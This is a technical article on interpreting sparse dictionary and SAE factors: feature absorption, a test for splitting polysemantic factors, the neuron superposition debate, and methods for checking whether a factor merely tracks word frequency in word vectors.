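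The right number of active factors is unknown for a real model. As a guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of factors, since factors that share ingredients point in more similar directions. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the true number. In SAEs for the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply below about 200 active factors, which was also about where the SAEs detected known concepts best. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The measure is better at ruling out a number that is much too low than at finding the best one. One number may not suit every factor, because at 750 active factors some of Gemma's factors seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

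The 2019 dictionary does not fix the number of active factors, but its penalty λ has a similar effect, since a higher λ leaves fewer factors active. We don't yet know whether Zhang and colleagues set λ too high for some of their unclear factors, but this would be quick to test because a run takes only a few hours.

### Absorption

Sparsity can also break up a general factor when more specific factors represent some of the cases it would otherwise cover. Chanin and colleagues studied this in 2024 and called it feature absorption. In an example from Peng and colleagues, every text about dogs contains the meanings "pet" and "dog", and every text about cats contains "pet" and "cat".

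With one factor for the whole family, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal, and it is active on all the texts. With two factors, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". Each text then needs only one active factor, but no factor is active on pets in general. With three factors, the dictionary can have "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. A strict limit on activity can still favour the combined factors, because a text about dogs needs only "pet plus dog" instead of both "pet" and "dog".

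Absorption is often partial, so the general factor remains but is inactive on some of the examples it should cover. Peng and colleagues tracked a factor for words that begin with *a* across dictionaries of different sizes. The table shows the share of examples with each beginning on which this factor was active.

| Factors in the dictionary | *ah-* | *ab-* | *ap-* | *as-* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
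| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate factors for *ab-*, *ap-* and *as-* covered most of those examples instead, so someone reading the general factor would find some words beginning with *a* and no reason why the others were missing. If the theme were less obvious than a first letter, the factor could easily look meaningless.

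The general factor recovered in the largest dictionary, which also allowed 128 active factors instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. In this case, the limit on active factors seems to have mattered more than dictionary size.

### The splitting test

If a factor mixes several meanings, its examples should fall into groups that each have a theme, and a better dictionary should have a separate factor for each group.

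1. **Collect examples from the whole range of activations.** A few hundred are better than the top fifty.
2. **Cluster them.** For word vectors, first subtract the factor's own contribution from each vector, since all the examples share it. The remainder shows what else the words have in common.
3. **Label each cluster separately.** The person or model that labels one cluster should not see the others. Clustering programs return clusters even for random words, so each label has to predict new members of its own cluster better than borrowed labels do.
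4. **Enlarge the dictionary.** Double the number of factors several times, and try more than one limit on active factors (or more than one λ). An SAE should not start with too few active factors, because in the simulations by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SAEs that did so still had many wrong factors after the limit reached its correct value.
5. **Match the new factors to the clusters.** Use half of each cluster to find the new factor that best picks out its members, and the other half to score it. Random groups of the same sizes give a baseline.

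If each cluster gets its own factor and the clusters are about unrelated things, the original factor was polysemantic. The reader can then study the new factors instead, including how closely each one follows word frequency.

Splitting alone is weaker evidence of several meanings, because clear factors split too. The largest dictionary of Peng and colleagues contains chains of increasingly specific factors, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. A food factor that splits into potatoes and other foods had only one meaning before the split.

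Someone has to read the clusters to judge whether the new factors are related, because the angle between the factors isn't enough to tell. Among the factors for two-letter beginnings such as *ap-* and *ad-*, the median cosine similarity was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 factors and 0.008 in the largest one, even though the beginnings were equally related in both.

### When the factor does not split

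About 70 per cent of the factors in the 4,096-factor dictionaries had a close match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries, so it is not unusual for an unclear factor to persist when the dictionary is enlarged. Its persistence makes it less likely that the factor is unclear because the smaller dictionary had too few factors, but it could still be a mixture.

The larger dictionary may still be too small. Peng and colleagues propose that every vector is a sum of a few basic features, and that a growing dictionary recovers these features roughly in order of how common they are. A mixture of two rare meanings might therefore separate only at a size nobody has tried. The theory also explains why a result can reverse as the dictionary grows, as it did for words beginning with *a*, so enlarging the dictionary once is not enough to tell the two kinds of factor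 apart.

The meanings may also be inseparable in the data. If two features are always active together, no dictionary can separate them, whatever its size. A larger dictionary trained under the same strict limit on active factors may keep mixing meanings too, for the reasons above.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A factor may disappear from the larger dictionary without splitting along any clusters, because different sets of factors can sometimes describe the same vectors about equally well. Its disappearance would then be weak evidence about what the original factor meant.

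The clusters are often better evidence. If no cluster has a label that beats borrowed ones, and the factor doesn't split, the factor is unlikely to have several hidden meanings. If the clusters have good labels, the factor is probably a mixture even if it doesn't split. A factor whose examples are all rare words needs particular care, since unrelated rare words may share a factor only because training rarely sampled them.

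Peng and colleagues worked with vectors for whole texts, so their figure of 70 per cent may not hold for word vectors. A text can combine many topics, while a GloVe vector averages over all the uses of one word. An unclear GloVe factor is best compared with the clear factors from the same dictionary, put through the same enlargement.

### Superposition and the dispute over neurons

Much of the concern about mixed meanings comes from research on neurons, the single units inside a network. In the standard account, published in 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that many neurons are polysemantic. Their example was a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

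The usual explanation for a factor with several meanings is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes this as x_p = Wx, where x holds the strengths of the true features, W is a table of their directions and x_p is the shorter vector that the model stores. In one of the paper's examples, two numbers store three features. The first number is the strength of feature 1, and the second is the strength of feature 2 minus that of feature 3. If the strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the model stores 0.5 and 0.2.

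A simplified SAE, without offsets or a sparsity penalty, turns these back into 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third looks inactive. If only one feature is active at a time, the same SAE recovers it exactly. Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is guaranteed when features are extremely sparse but can fail otherwise. A weak activation can therefore come from a strong feature that another feature has partly cancelled.

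Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition in neurons. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

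On this view, most apparent mixing comes from a meaning that grew gradually. One neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and then the phrase *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*. A reader who saw only the final examples might find no connection between them.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the word *John*. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

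That figure is a narrower measure than the old claim about cats and cars requires. A neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without adding both at once. Cammarata's 90 per cent is more relevant to that claim, but it depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one job, as the essay acknowledges.

Other evidence supports this view but doesn't settle the matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, grouped each neuron's activations by the role they play in the model's computation. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some were genuinely polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE factors.

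The most direct criticism so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which reports a test of 23 open models. The number of neurons needed per token to keep predictions almost unchanged rose with model size, from about 14,000 to 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family. This makes a large model harder to read even if each neuron is clear. The group has announced, but not yet reported, a labelling study of the 90 per cent estimate.

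Learned factors could mix several meanings even if neurons did not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that a model's layers read and add to, but not in the neurons. Many SAEs describe the residual stream. Word vectors are similar, since GloVe has to fit everything it records about each of 1.9 million words into 300 numbers. The causes of mixing in a dictionary also don't depend on whether the model's neurons are mixed.

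If the clusters of a factor in a language model seem unrelated, they may still share an output, as with the *John* neuron. The reader can also check which words the model tends to produce next. Word vectors don't produce a next word, so this check isn't possible for them.

Separating positive from negative activations helps only with factors that can have both. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's output as its activation times one fixed vector, so a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction and may well have a different meaning. In Cui and colleagues' example, the second stored number is positive when feature 2 is stronger and negative when feature 3 is. A principal component of a set of word vectors also has two ends, and each end needs its own word list and label.

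The factors of Zhang and colleagues, and those of ordinary SAEs, never have negative activations. If such a factor has a second meaning, it has to be among the positive activations, and clustering them is the way to look for it.

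## Measuring whether a factor follows word frequency

If a factor is still unclear after a fair reading and doesn't split into several themes, it may just follow word frequency. A plot and two correlations are enough to check this, but they are easy to misread.

### The procedure for one factor

The first step is to plot each word's activation against the logarithm of its frequency. Without the logarithm, a few words like *the* would stretch the axis so far that the rest of the vocabulary would be crowded at one end. The word counts should come from the same text as the vectors, because a word can be rare in one collection and common in another. It helps to divide the frequency axis into bands, each covering a doubling of frequency. The plot can then show, for each band, the share of words on which the factor is active and the median activation of those words.

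The next step is to compute Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations and the frequencies separately, then correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means there is no overall upward or downward trend. The plot is still necessary, because a factor that is strongest on words of medium frequency can also score 0.

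The correlation is worth computing both over all words and over only the words on which the factor is active. If a factor is active on exactly the 1,000 most frequent words but its strength varies randomly among them, the correlation over active words is about zero, even though frequency alone determines which words activate it. A factor with a medical meaning might show the opposite pattern, with frequency affecting only its strength. If it is stronger on *hospital* than on the names of obscure procedures, the correlation over active words is positive, but the correlation over all words stays near zero because most common words have nothing to do with medicine.

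The last step is to compute a baseline by shuffling the frequencies among the words, so that *the* might get the count of *litoria*, and refitting the factors to the same vectors. Any correlation between the new factors and the shuffled frequencies comes from the fitting procedure or from chance. Refitting is necessary for a dictionary like that of Zhang and colleagues, whose training used the frequencies. If the fitting doesn't use frequency, shuffling the counts and recomputing the correlation is enough.

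With a large vocabulary, almost any factor will correlate more strongly with the real word counts than with shuffled ones. For 250,000 words without ties, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so a correlation of 0.02 is highly statistically significant but too small to explain the factor. Comparing the factor's correlation with those of the other factors in its dictionary is more useful. If someone picked the factor because it had the highest correlation of 1,000, the fair comparison is with the highest correlation in each refitted dictionary.

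### Zeros, rare words and cut-offs

Most activations in a sparse dictionary are zero, and all the words with zero activation share one tied rank. This limits how high the correlation over all words can go. If a factor is active on a share p of the vocabulary, and its activations rank the most frequent words in perfect order, the correlation is

√(1 − (1 − p)³)

This maximum is 0.52 for a factor active on 10 per cent of the vocabulary and 0.17 for one active on 1 per cent. A correlation of 0.15 could therefore come from a sparse factor that follows frequency almost perfectly or from a much denser one that follows it weakly. Dividing the correlation by its maximum makes factors of different densities easier to compare.

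In an idealised Zipf vocabulary whose rarest words occur once, those words make up half of all word types. Their frequencies are tied, and their true order is unknown. A correlation over types gives each of them as much weight as *the*, so a factor that rises steadily across the common words can get a low score because it is erratic among the rare ones.

A minimum count removes much of this noise, but also much of the vocabulary. In the same idealised vocabulary, a minimum of 10 occurrences removes 90 per cent of types and a minimum of 100 removes 99 per cent. The narrower range of frequencies usually weakens the correlation, and a trend confined to rare words disappears. A report should therefore give the correlation with no cut-off and with several different ones.

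A cut-off can also make a frequency factor look stronger than it is. The remaining words are all fairly common, so a factor that favours common words will have large values on nearly all of them. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found the clearest published example this way.

### Axis 57

Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors for 253,854 words from text8, a small corpus of Wikipedia text. They used the skip-gram method, which adjusts each word's vector to predict the words around it. They then applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the vectors to look for factors.

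ICA first centres, rotates and rescales the vectors so that the 300 numbers in each one are uncorrelated across the vocabulary and equally variable. Many rotations would preserve both properties. ICA chooses the one that makes the numbers as statistically independent as possible, by finding directions along which the distribution of words is least like a bell curve. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a direction with a very different distribution is less likely to be a mixture. Along such a direction, most words typically lie near zero and a few have large values. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) found that each axis had its own meaning, such as *italian* or *cars*, and that principal component analysis gave less clear patterns.

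Unlike the 2019 dictionary, ICA produces only as many factors as the vectors have dimensions. It also lacks the dictionary's penalty that sets activations to zero, so the limit from tied zeros doesn't apply. Like a principal component, an ICA axis has two ends, so a strong negative correlation with frequency is as informative as a positive one. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) lists, for each end, the words that have their largest value there. These lists would show whether a suspected frequency axis is the main component of any word.

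Most of the axes that Oyama and colleagues print are easy to name. Axis 0 has *dishes*, *sauce*, *fried*, *dish* and *cooked*, and Axis 82 has *beer*, *beers*, *ale*, *brewing* and *yeast*. Axis 57 has *s*, *and*, *was*, *in* and *by*. (The *s* is probably left over from possessives, since text8 contains no punctuation.)

Axis 57 first appeared as a streak in a heatmap of the top words from many axes. Words about food, religion and computing all had large values on it. The heatmap included only words with at least 100 occurrences, so Oyama and colleagues suspected that word frequency explained the streak. In an appendix, they plotted the correlation between word frequency and component value for the 100 axes with the most skewed distributions, and the correlation for Axis 57 was particularly high. They also plotted frequency against component value for individual axes, with a regression line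 fitted to words that occur at least 10 times. The heatmap's words tend to have larger values than rarer words on Axis 57, but not on Axis 0, which has little correlation with frequency.

They concluded that Axis 57 is related more to word frequency than to any specific meaning. ICA gives every word type the same weight, so the bias toward frequent words was probably already in the vectors. But the appendix covers only a third of the axes, so some of the other 200 may also follow word frequency, though more weakly.

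Another result in the paper fits this conclusion. Oyama and colleagues measure the dependence between two axes by multiplying each word's squared values on them and averaging over all words. Independent axes score 1. For each of six axes with clear themes, they looked for the axis whose score with it was closest to 1. Axis 57 was the closest for two of them, scoring 0.993 with the axis headed by *rabbi* and 0.996 with the one headed by *blood*. An axis for word frequency should be independent of subject matter, but so should an axis for grammar.

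Their word-intrusion score can't distinguish between these explanations either, because the intruder words come from the lower half of the axis being tested. On Axis 57, that half probably consists mostly of rarer words.

### Frequency or grammar

The top five words of Axis 57 are all grammatical markers or function words, which are also among the most frequent words in English. Its word list and its correlation with frequency are therefore consistent with an axis for either grammar or frequency.

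We can separate them by comparing function words with content words of the same frequency. The made-up averages below cover two frequency bands, 100 to 200 and 1,000 to 2,000 occurrences per million words.

| Words | Frequency only | Grammar only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, lower band (*river*, *hospital*) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Function words, lower band (*whom*, *beyond*) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
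| Content words, higher band (*time*, *new*) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Function words, higher band (*into*, *could*) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the factor follows only frequency, the two kinds of word have equal averages within each band, and both averages rise from the lower band to the higher. If it follows only grammar, the averages differ within each band, but neither rises from the lower band to the higher. Averages that differ within each band and also rise between bands suggest that the factor follows both frequency and grammar.

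The overall correlation would hide this. Suppose the lower band contains 10 function words and 90 content words, and the higher band contains 60 function words and 40 content words. The grammar-only factor then averages 0.38 in the lower band and 1.28 in the higher one, so it more than triples with frequency although frequency has no effect on it. The frequency-only factor averages 1.86 on function words and 1.31 on content words, so it seems to respond more strongly to function words although it doesn't depend on grammar.

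The bands have to be narrow, since function words may still be more frequent than content words within a wide band. Pairing each function word with the content word closest to it in frequency is stricter. The most common function words can't be paired this way, because no English content word is as common as *the* or *of*. Most of the top words of Axis 57 are in this group, so they are the least useful for deciding what the axis represents. Uncommon function words such as *whereby* and *amongst*, and common content words such as *city* and *war*, would be more informative. Oyama and colleagues don't report this comparison, so Axis 57 could be a frequency axis, a grammar axis or both.

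Besides grammar, a factor could follow how many senses a word has or how wide a range of contexts it occurs in, since both tend to increase with frequency. The same method can test for these by grouping words of equal frequency by their number of dictionary senses or by how varied their neighbours are. However, these properties are so closely related that matching words on one will often leave a difference in another. Experiments that use shuffled text or invented words to change a word's frequency without changing its use come closer to isolating the cause.

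A matched comparison can change whether a latent's description holds up. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures, where the tokens are amino acids. A language model described some latents as active where a protein binds zinc. Those latents respond mostly to histidine and cysteine, so a comparison with all amino acids would have made the description look accurate just because it identified the right amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook therefore compared zinc-binding histidines and cysteines with other histidines and cysteines, and the four zinc latents still favoured the binding sites by a factor of 6 to 13. Other descriptions did worse. Of the seven latents that responded at least weakly to many occurrences of their preferred amino acid, six had descriptions that made a testable claim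 about context, and only two of those claims held up.

### Comparing SAE factors of similar density

An SAE factor can have a different activation each time a word occurs, so those activations have to be combined into one number per word before they can be correlated with word frequency. The average activation works reasonably well, as does the share of occurrences on which the factor is active. The maximum works poorly because a word that occurs 10,000 times has many more chances of an unusually high activation than a word that occurs ten times. Using it would create a correlation with frequency even if the factor's activations were random.

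Factors are hard to compare when their densities differ. A factor that is active on every occurrence of one word, and only there, has a density equal to that word's frequency, so dense factors will often involve common words whether or not the factors have a clear meaning. Many other measurements depend on density because a rarely active factor provides fewer examples. An unclear factor should therefore be compared with clear factors that are active about equally often.

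In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well a text's embedding predicts which SAE latents are active in it. They measured this with average precision, on which random guessing scores about 0.02 for a latent active in 2 per cent of texts and about 0.09 for one active in 9 per cent. They adjusted the scores for this difference, and also grouped latents into narrow bands by density, the share of texts in which a latent is active. The highest density in each band was about 1.4 times the lowest. Predictability still varied widely within each band, so density didn't explain all of it. To test an unclear factor, one could take the clear factors in a band of the same width around it, compute each one's correlation with word frequency, and see whether the unclear factor's correlation lies outside their range.

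Reweighting is an alternative when the aim is to compare whole dictionaries. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a feature is active on new texts that resemble its known examples. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. Larger SAEs might have scored lower only because their features had different densities. Tian and colleagues therefore weighted the features so that every SAE had the same distribution of densities, and the average still declined with size. Under this weighting, if a density band held 10 per cent of one SAE's features but 20 per cent of the common distribution, each feature in it would count double.

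However, weighting can't bring back features missing from the sample. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. The share left out rose from 51 per cent in the smaller SAEs to 79 per cent in the largest. Their result therefore doesn't cover the rarest features, which are often the ones someone with an unclear factor wants to know about.

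A cruder method is to match only the total activity of two groups. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares features that reappear after retraining with less dense features that don't. It switches off four times as many of the less dense features to make up for the difference in density, yet this damages the SAE's reconstruction much less than switching off the features that reappear. But groups with equal total activity can contain features with very different densities, so this method is better for comparing groups than for judging one factor.

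Matching on density can also hide a real effect if it leaves only one part of the density range. Jedryszek and Crook first compared the most and least reproducible latents at equal density and found no difference in how interpretable they were, but both groups were in a high-density band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. They then tested separate bands against known biological labels. Selecting reproducible latents raised the share that matched a label by a factor of 1.72 between the 20th and 60th percentiles of density, but made no improvement in the top fifth. They chose the lower band for their main experiment partly because of such results, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. A comparison for an unclear factor should at least include the density bands on either side of its own.

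Very dense factors need their own band. Sun and colleagues' 10 per cent threshold is a convenient lower limit, but too few factors above it may have a clear meaning for a good comparison.

### Why densities are so uneven

A few very dense factors and a long tail of rare ones are normal in an SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes a dictionary of 4,096 factors with 32 active per token, so the average density is 32/4,096, or 0.78 per cent. The densities have a long, smooth tail even on a logarithmic scale, and no factor was permanently inactive.

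*Latent Terms* compares SAE factors directly with words. Over a large collection of texts, the frequencies of the factors roughly follow Zipf's law, but there is a pronounced group of extremely common factors at the top, and the curve after it is less steep than the one for words. Some flattening at the top is unavoidable. If the 4,096 densities in the speech model were exactly inversely proportional to rank, the densest factor would have to be active on 360 per cent of tokens, which is impossible.

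Part of the unevenness probably comes from words themselves. About a third of the factors in *Latent Terms* respond to a particular word form, such as *bridge* or *normal*, and so have densities close to those words' frequencies. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests more broadly that factors are units of a model's computation much as words are units of a sentence. Its evidence comes from SAEs that fix in advance how many tokens each factor may be active on. SAEs whose densities followed a Zipf distribution preserved the language model's performance better than SAEs with equal densities, by more than 10 per cent on the paper's measure. This supports an uneven distribution but not the analogy with words as the explanation for it, since many other uneven distributions might also have done better than equal densities.

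Uneven data can also leave rare subjects with too few factors. In an experiment with artificial data, *Position* (2025) grouped the true features into clusters whose probabilities followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 2. The number of SAE factors per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's probability to the power 1.256, so a cluster twice as common got about 2.4 times as many. The SAE recovered only the most common clusters well. Real language has a smaller exponent, so the effect there should be milder. Still, an unclear factor that is active mainly on rare words may have a poorly learned meaning rather than none, and its correlation with frequency would look much the same either way.

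## How word frequency gets into the vectors themselves

If common and rare words already have systematically different vectors, a frequency factor in the dictionary describes them accurately, and changing how the dictionary samples words won't remove the difference. Several experiments have found such differences. The simplest explanation of how they can produce a factor comes from psychological testing and long predates word vectors.

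### Difficulty factors in psychological tests

Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few abilities that explain why people's results on different test items are correlated. In 1941 Guilford applied it to ten subtests of pitch discrimination, which used pairs of tones 0.5 to 30 cycles per second apart. Bond (1994) recounts in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* that Guilford found three factors. The largest mattered less and less as the subtests got harder. Another was strongest for differences of 2 to 5 cycles, and the last for differences of 5 to 12. Guilford had no explanation for the factors but accepted that they were distinct abilities.

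A few months later, Ferguson (1941) gave a statistical explanation for such factors in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*. The more two items differ in difficulty, the lower their maximum possible correlation, so a test with several levels of difficulty tends to produce additional factors.

A small example shows how. Suppose that four items measure one ability perfectly, so anyone who passes a hard item also passes the easy ones. Out of 100 people, 90 pass items A and B, and 10 pass items C and D. Everyone gets the same result on A as on B, so these two have a correlation of 1, and so do C and D. But 80 people pass A and fail C, which lowers the correlation between those two to

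(0.10 − 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.09 ≈ 0.11

Here 0.10 is the share of people who pass both items, 0.90 × 0.10 is the share we would expect if the items were unrelated, and 0.09 is the variance of each item.

The eigenvalues of the correlation table measure how much of the total variance each factor accounts for. They are 2 × (1 + 0.11) = 2.22, 2 × (1 − 0.11) = 1.78, and two zeros. A common rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, so an analyst who follows it would report two abilities when there is only one.

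The factor with eigenvalue 2.22 adds up all four standardised item scores. The other one subtracts the hard items from the easy ones, so it looks like a factor for difficulty. People's scores on the two factors (halved, to match the eigenvalues) are:

| Group | Share of people | Sum of all items | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all four items | 10% | 3.33 | −2.67 |
| Pass only the easy items | 80% | 0 | 0.67 |
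| Pass none | 10% | −3.33 | −2.67 |

The difficulty factor separates the middle group from both extremes. A person's score on the overall factor exactly determines their score on the difficulty factor, yet the correlation between the two is zero because the relation is a curve. Factor analysis fits straight lines, so it needs another factor to describe the curve.

The effect depends on a large difference in difficulty. With pass rates of 70 and 30 per cent, the eigenvalues are 2.86 and 1.14. With 60 and 40 per cent, they are 3.33 and 0.67, so the rule would keep only one factor. *Conditions leading to the observation of a difficulty effect* also reports that items of extreme difficulty make a one-factor model fit badly. Word frequencies differ by far more than the pass rates in any ordinary test.

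In *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, McDonald (1967) found such a curve in real results from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual puzzles. The subtests' loadings on one factor (how strongly each subtest depends on it) were a linear function of their average scores, and this factor matched the squared term in a model with a single ability. Comparing loadings with average scores is analogous to comparing a factor's activations with word frequency.

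But a factor that follows difficulty may still be real. McDonald pointed out that easy and hard tasks can differ in kind, and suggested Guilford's pitch test as a possible example. Bond finds separate hearing abilities implausible within such a narrow range of tones. The correlations alone can't settle this. *Methodology Review* (Hattie, 1985) describes 1974 simulations by McDonald and Ahlawat in which a factor whose loadings followed difficulty was not necessarily spurious, and a factor caused by curvature did not necessarily follow difficulty. McDonald and Ahlawat proposed replacing the term "difficulty factors" with "factors due to nonlinearity".

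The example carries over to text if we replace people with documents and items with words, and count a word as passed when it occurs in a document. A word in 90 per cent of documents and a word in 10 per cent can't have a correlation above 0.11, even if the rarer word occurs only where the common one does. Factors computed from these correlations could therefore separate common words from rare ones even when they all share a single topic. Word2vec and GloVe use different formulas, so this shows only that a frequency factor can arise this way.

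### Predicting frequency from a word vector

Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, tested whether a word's frequency can be predicted from its vector. They took 50-dimensional vectors from six embedding methods, all trained on Wikipedia text, and trained a linear classifier on each set to tell rare words from frequent ones. They repeated this with various cutoffs between 100 and 50,000 occurrences, keeping the class balance the same. They also rescaled every vector to length 1 so that the classifier could use only its direction.

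All six methods did better than guessing. With GloVe, the classifier was right almost every time when the frequency cutoff was 1,000 occurrences or fewer. This is surprising because GloVe has an intercept for each word, a separate number that should account for the word's overall frequency.

The classifier might have succeeded by recognising function words. Schnabel and colleagues argue that language itself can't explain most of the differences between methods. GloVe and CBOW, a version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, did best on the paper's tests of word meaning, but their vectors differed greatly in how well they revealed word frequency. This is good evidence that the embedding method matters, though GloVe could also have captured more grammar than CBOW.

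The direction that best separated rare from frequent words changed gradually as the dividing line moved. Frequency may therefore follow a curve through the space, as ability does in the four-item example. If so, a dictionary might need several factors to describe that curve, perhaps one for the most common words and another for the rarest. That would fit the two kinds of factor Zhang and colleagues described. But the classifier could use all 50 numbers in a vector, so its success doesn't show that any one factor follows frequency closely.

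In the vectors from C&W, one of the six methods, Schnabel and colleagues also found a strong relation between a word's frequency and its position in lists of nearest neighbours. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) restates this as a general rule that words of similar frequency lie closer together. Schnabel and colleagues measured the relation only for C&W, though later experiments found a similar pattern in GloVe.

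### The same word at different frequencies

In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) changed the frequency of words without changing their use. They replaced each occurrence of a word such as *cat* with one of several invented words, chosen at random. About half of the occurrences became CAT_1, a quarter CAT_2, an eighth CAT_3 and so on. The invented words therefore had nearly the same contexts but very different frequencies.

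They did this for *the* and for eight randomly chosen words that each occurred at least 10,000 times. They used CBOW to train 100-dimensional vectors on 482 million words of Wikipedia, leaving out words that occurred fewer than 128 times. That cutoff allowed six copies of *protestant*, the rarest of which occurred about 200 times, and 18 copies of *the*, ranging from about 19 million occurrences to about 145.

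Frequency changed both the length and the direction of the vectors. For each word, the more common copies had longer vectors, and a plot of length against frequency was close to a straight line. The lines for different words rarely crossed, so a word with a longer vector than another at one frequency usually had a longer one at other frequencies too. As copies of *the* became rarer, the direction of their vectors moved steadily away from that of the most common copy, and the other words showed the same trend over shorter ranges. Since the contexts were the same, meaning and grammar can't explain these differences.

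Wilson and Schakel also scattered a meaningless word, VOID, at random through the text until it made up 0.5 per cent of all words, then split it in the same way. All its copies had short vectors, about 2.5 in length. The seven rarest copies pointed in unrelated directions, nearly perpendicular to one another, although the most common of the seven occurred about 19,000 times. A word that can appear anywhere needs far more examples before its vector settles than a word with a few typical contexts. (The paper is inconsistent about the six most common copies, whose direction changes smoothly with frequency in one passage and is constant in another.)

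Another experiment kept frequency fixed and replaced a growing share of a word's contexts with random ones. The vector's length again fell roughly linearly. Its direction changed only moderately until all the contexts were random, when it became almost perpendicular to the original. A short vector can therefore belong to a rare word or to a common word with very varied contexts.

A word vector's length affects its activations when a dictionary uses a fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose two word vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a factor, and no other factor interferes. If one vector has length 4, its overlap is 0.4 and its activation is zero. If the other has length 8, its overlap is 0.8 and its activation is 0.3. Where frequent words have longer vectors, this threshold alone could make a weak factor follow frequency.

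We can test whether vector length causes the factor's correlation with frequency by rescaling all the vectors to length 1, lowering the penalty λ to match, and fitting the dictionary again. If the correlation disappears, length was probably the cause. If it remains, the vectors' directions also contain information about frequency, as Schnabel and colleagues found.

### Training on shuffled text

A shared frequency factor would require the vectors of different words to turn the same way as the words become rarer. Wilson and Schakel did not establish this, because they compared copies of the same word. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence on this point in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. They shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, about 1.2 billion tokens, so every word kept its frequency but its neighbours no longer had anything to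 do with its meaning or grammar.

They trained 300-dimensional vectors on the real and the shuffled text with skip-gram, fastText and GloVe, leaving out words that occurred fewer than 100 times. They then grouped words by frequency and measured the average cosine similarity of 500 random word pairs for each combination of groups. If the vectors did not encode frequency, all the averages for the shuffled text would be about the same.

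In the shuffled text, words with about 10,000 or more occurrences were highly similar to one another under all three methods, and similarity fell in different ways for other combinations of frequencies. Four more shuffles gave the same pattern, as did a measure based on the distance between vectors. In the real text, GloVe also gave moderate to high similarity between words in the same frequency group and low similarity between words in very different groups.

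Valentini and colleagues then took 100 words from each frequency group, rescaled their vectors to length 1, and ran principal component analysis on them. The two directions along which the vectors varied most both followed frequency closely, and more clearly in the shuffled text than in the real text. The vectors of different words therefore shift in shared directions as frequency changes. But this sample contains far more common words than a random draw from the vocabulary would, which probably makes frequency more prominent. In a full vocabulary, where most words are rare, the vectors might vary more along other directions.

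Similarity depended on word frequency in all 78 combinations of settings that Valentini and colleagues tested, 6 for GloVe and 36 each for skip-gram and fastText. They varied how many neighbouring words counted as context and whether to add together the two vectors learned for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. For skip-gram and fastText, they also varied how many random words training used for contrast and how it chose them. No setting consistently made the dependence weaker or stronger when they used cosine similarity.

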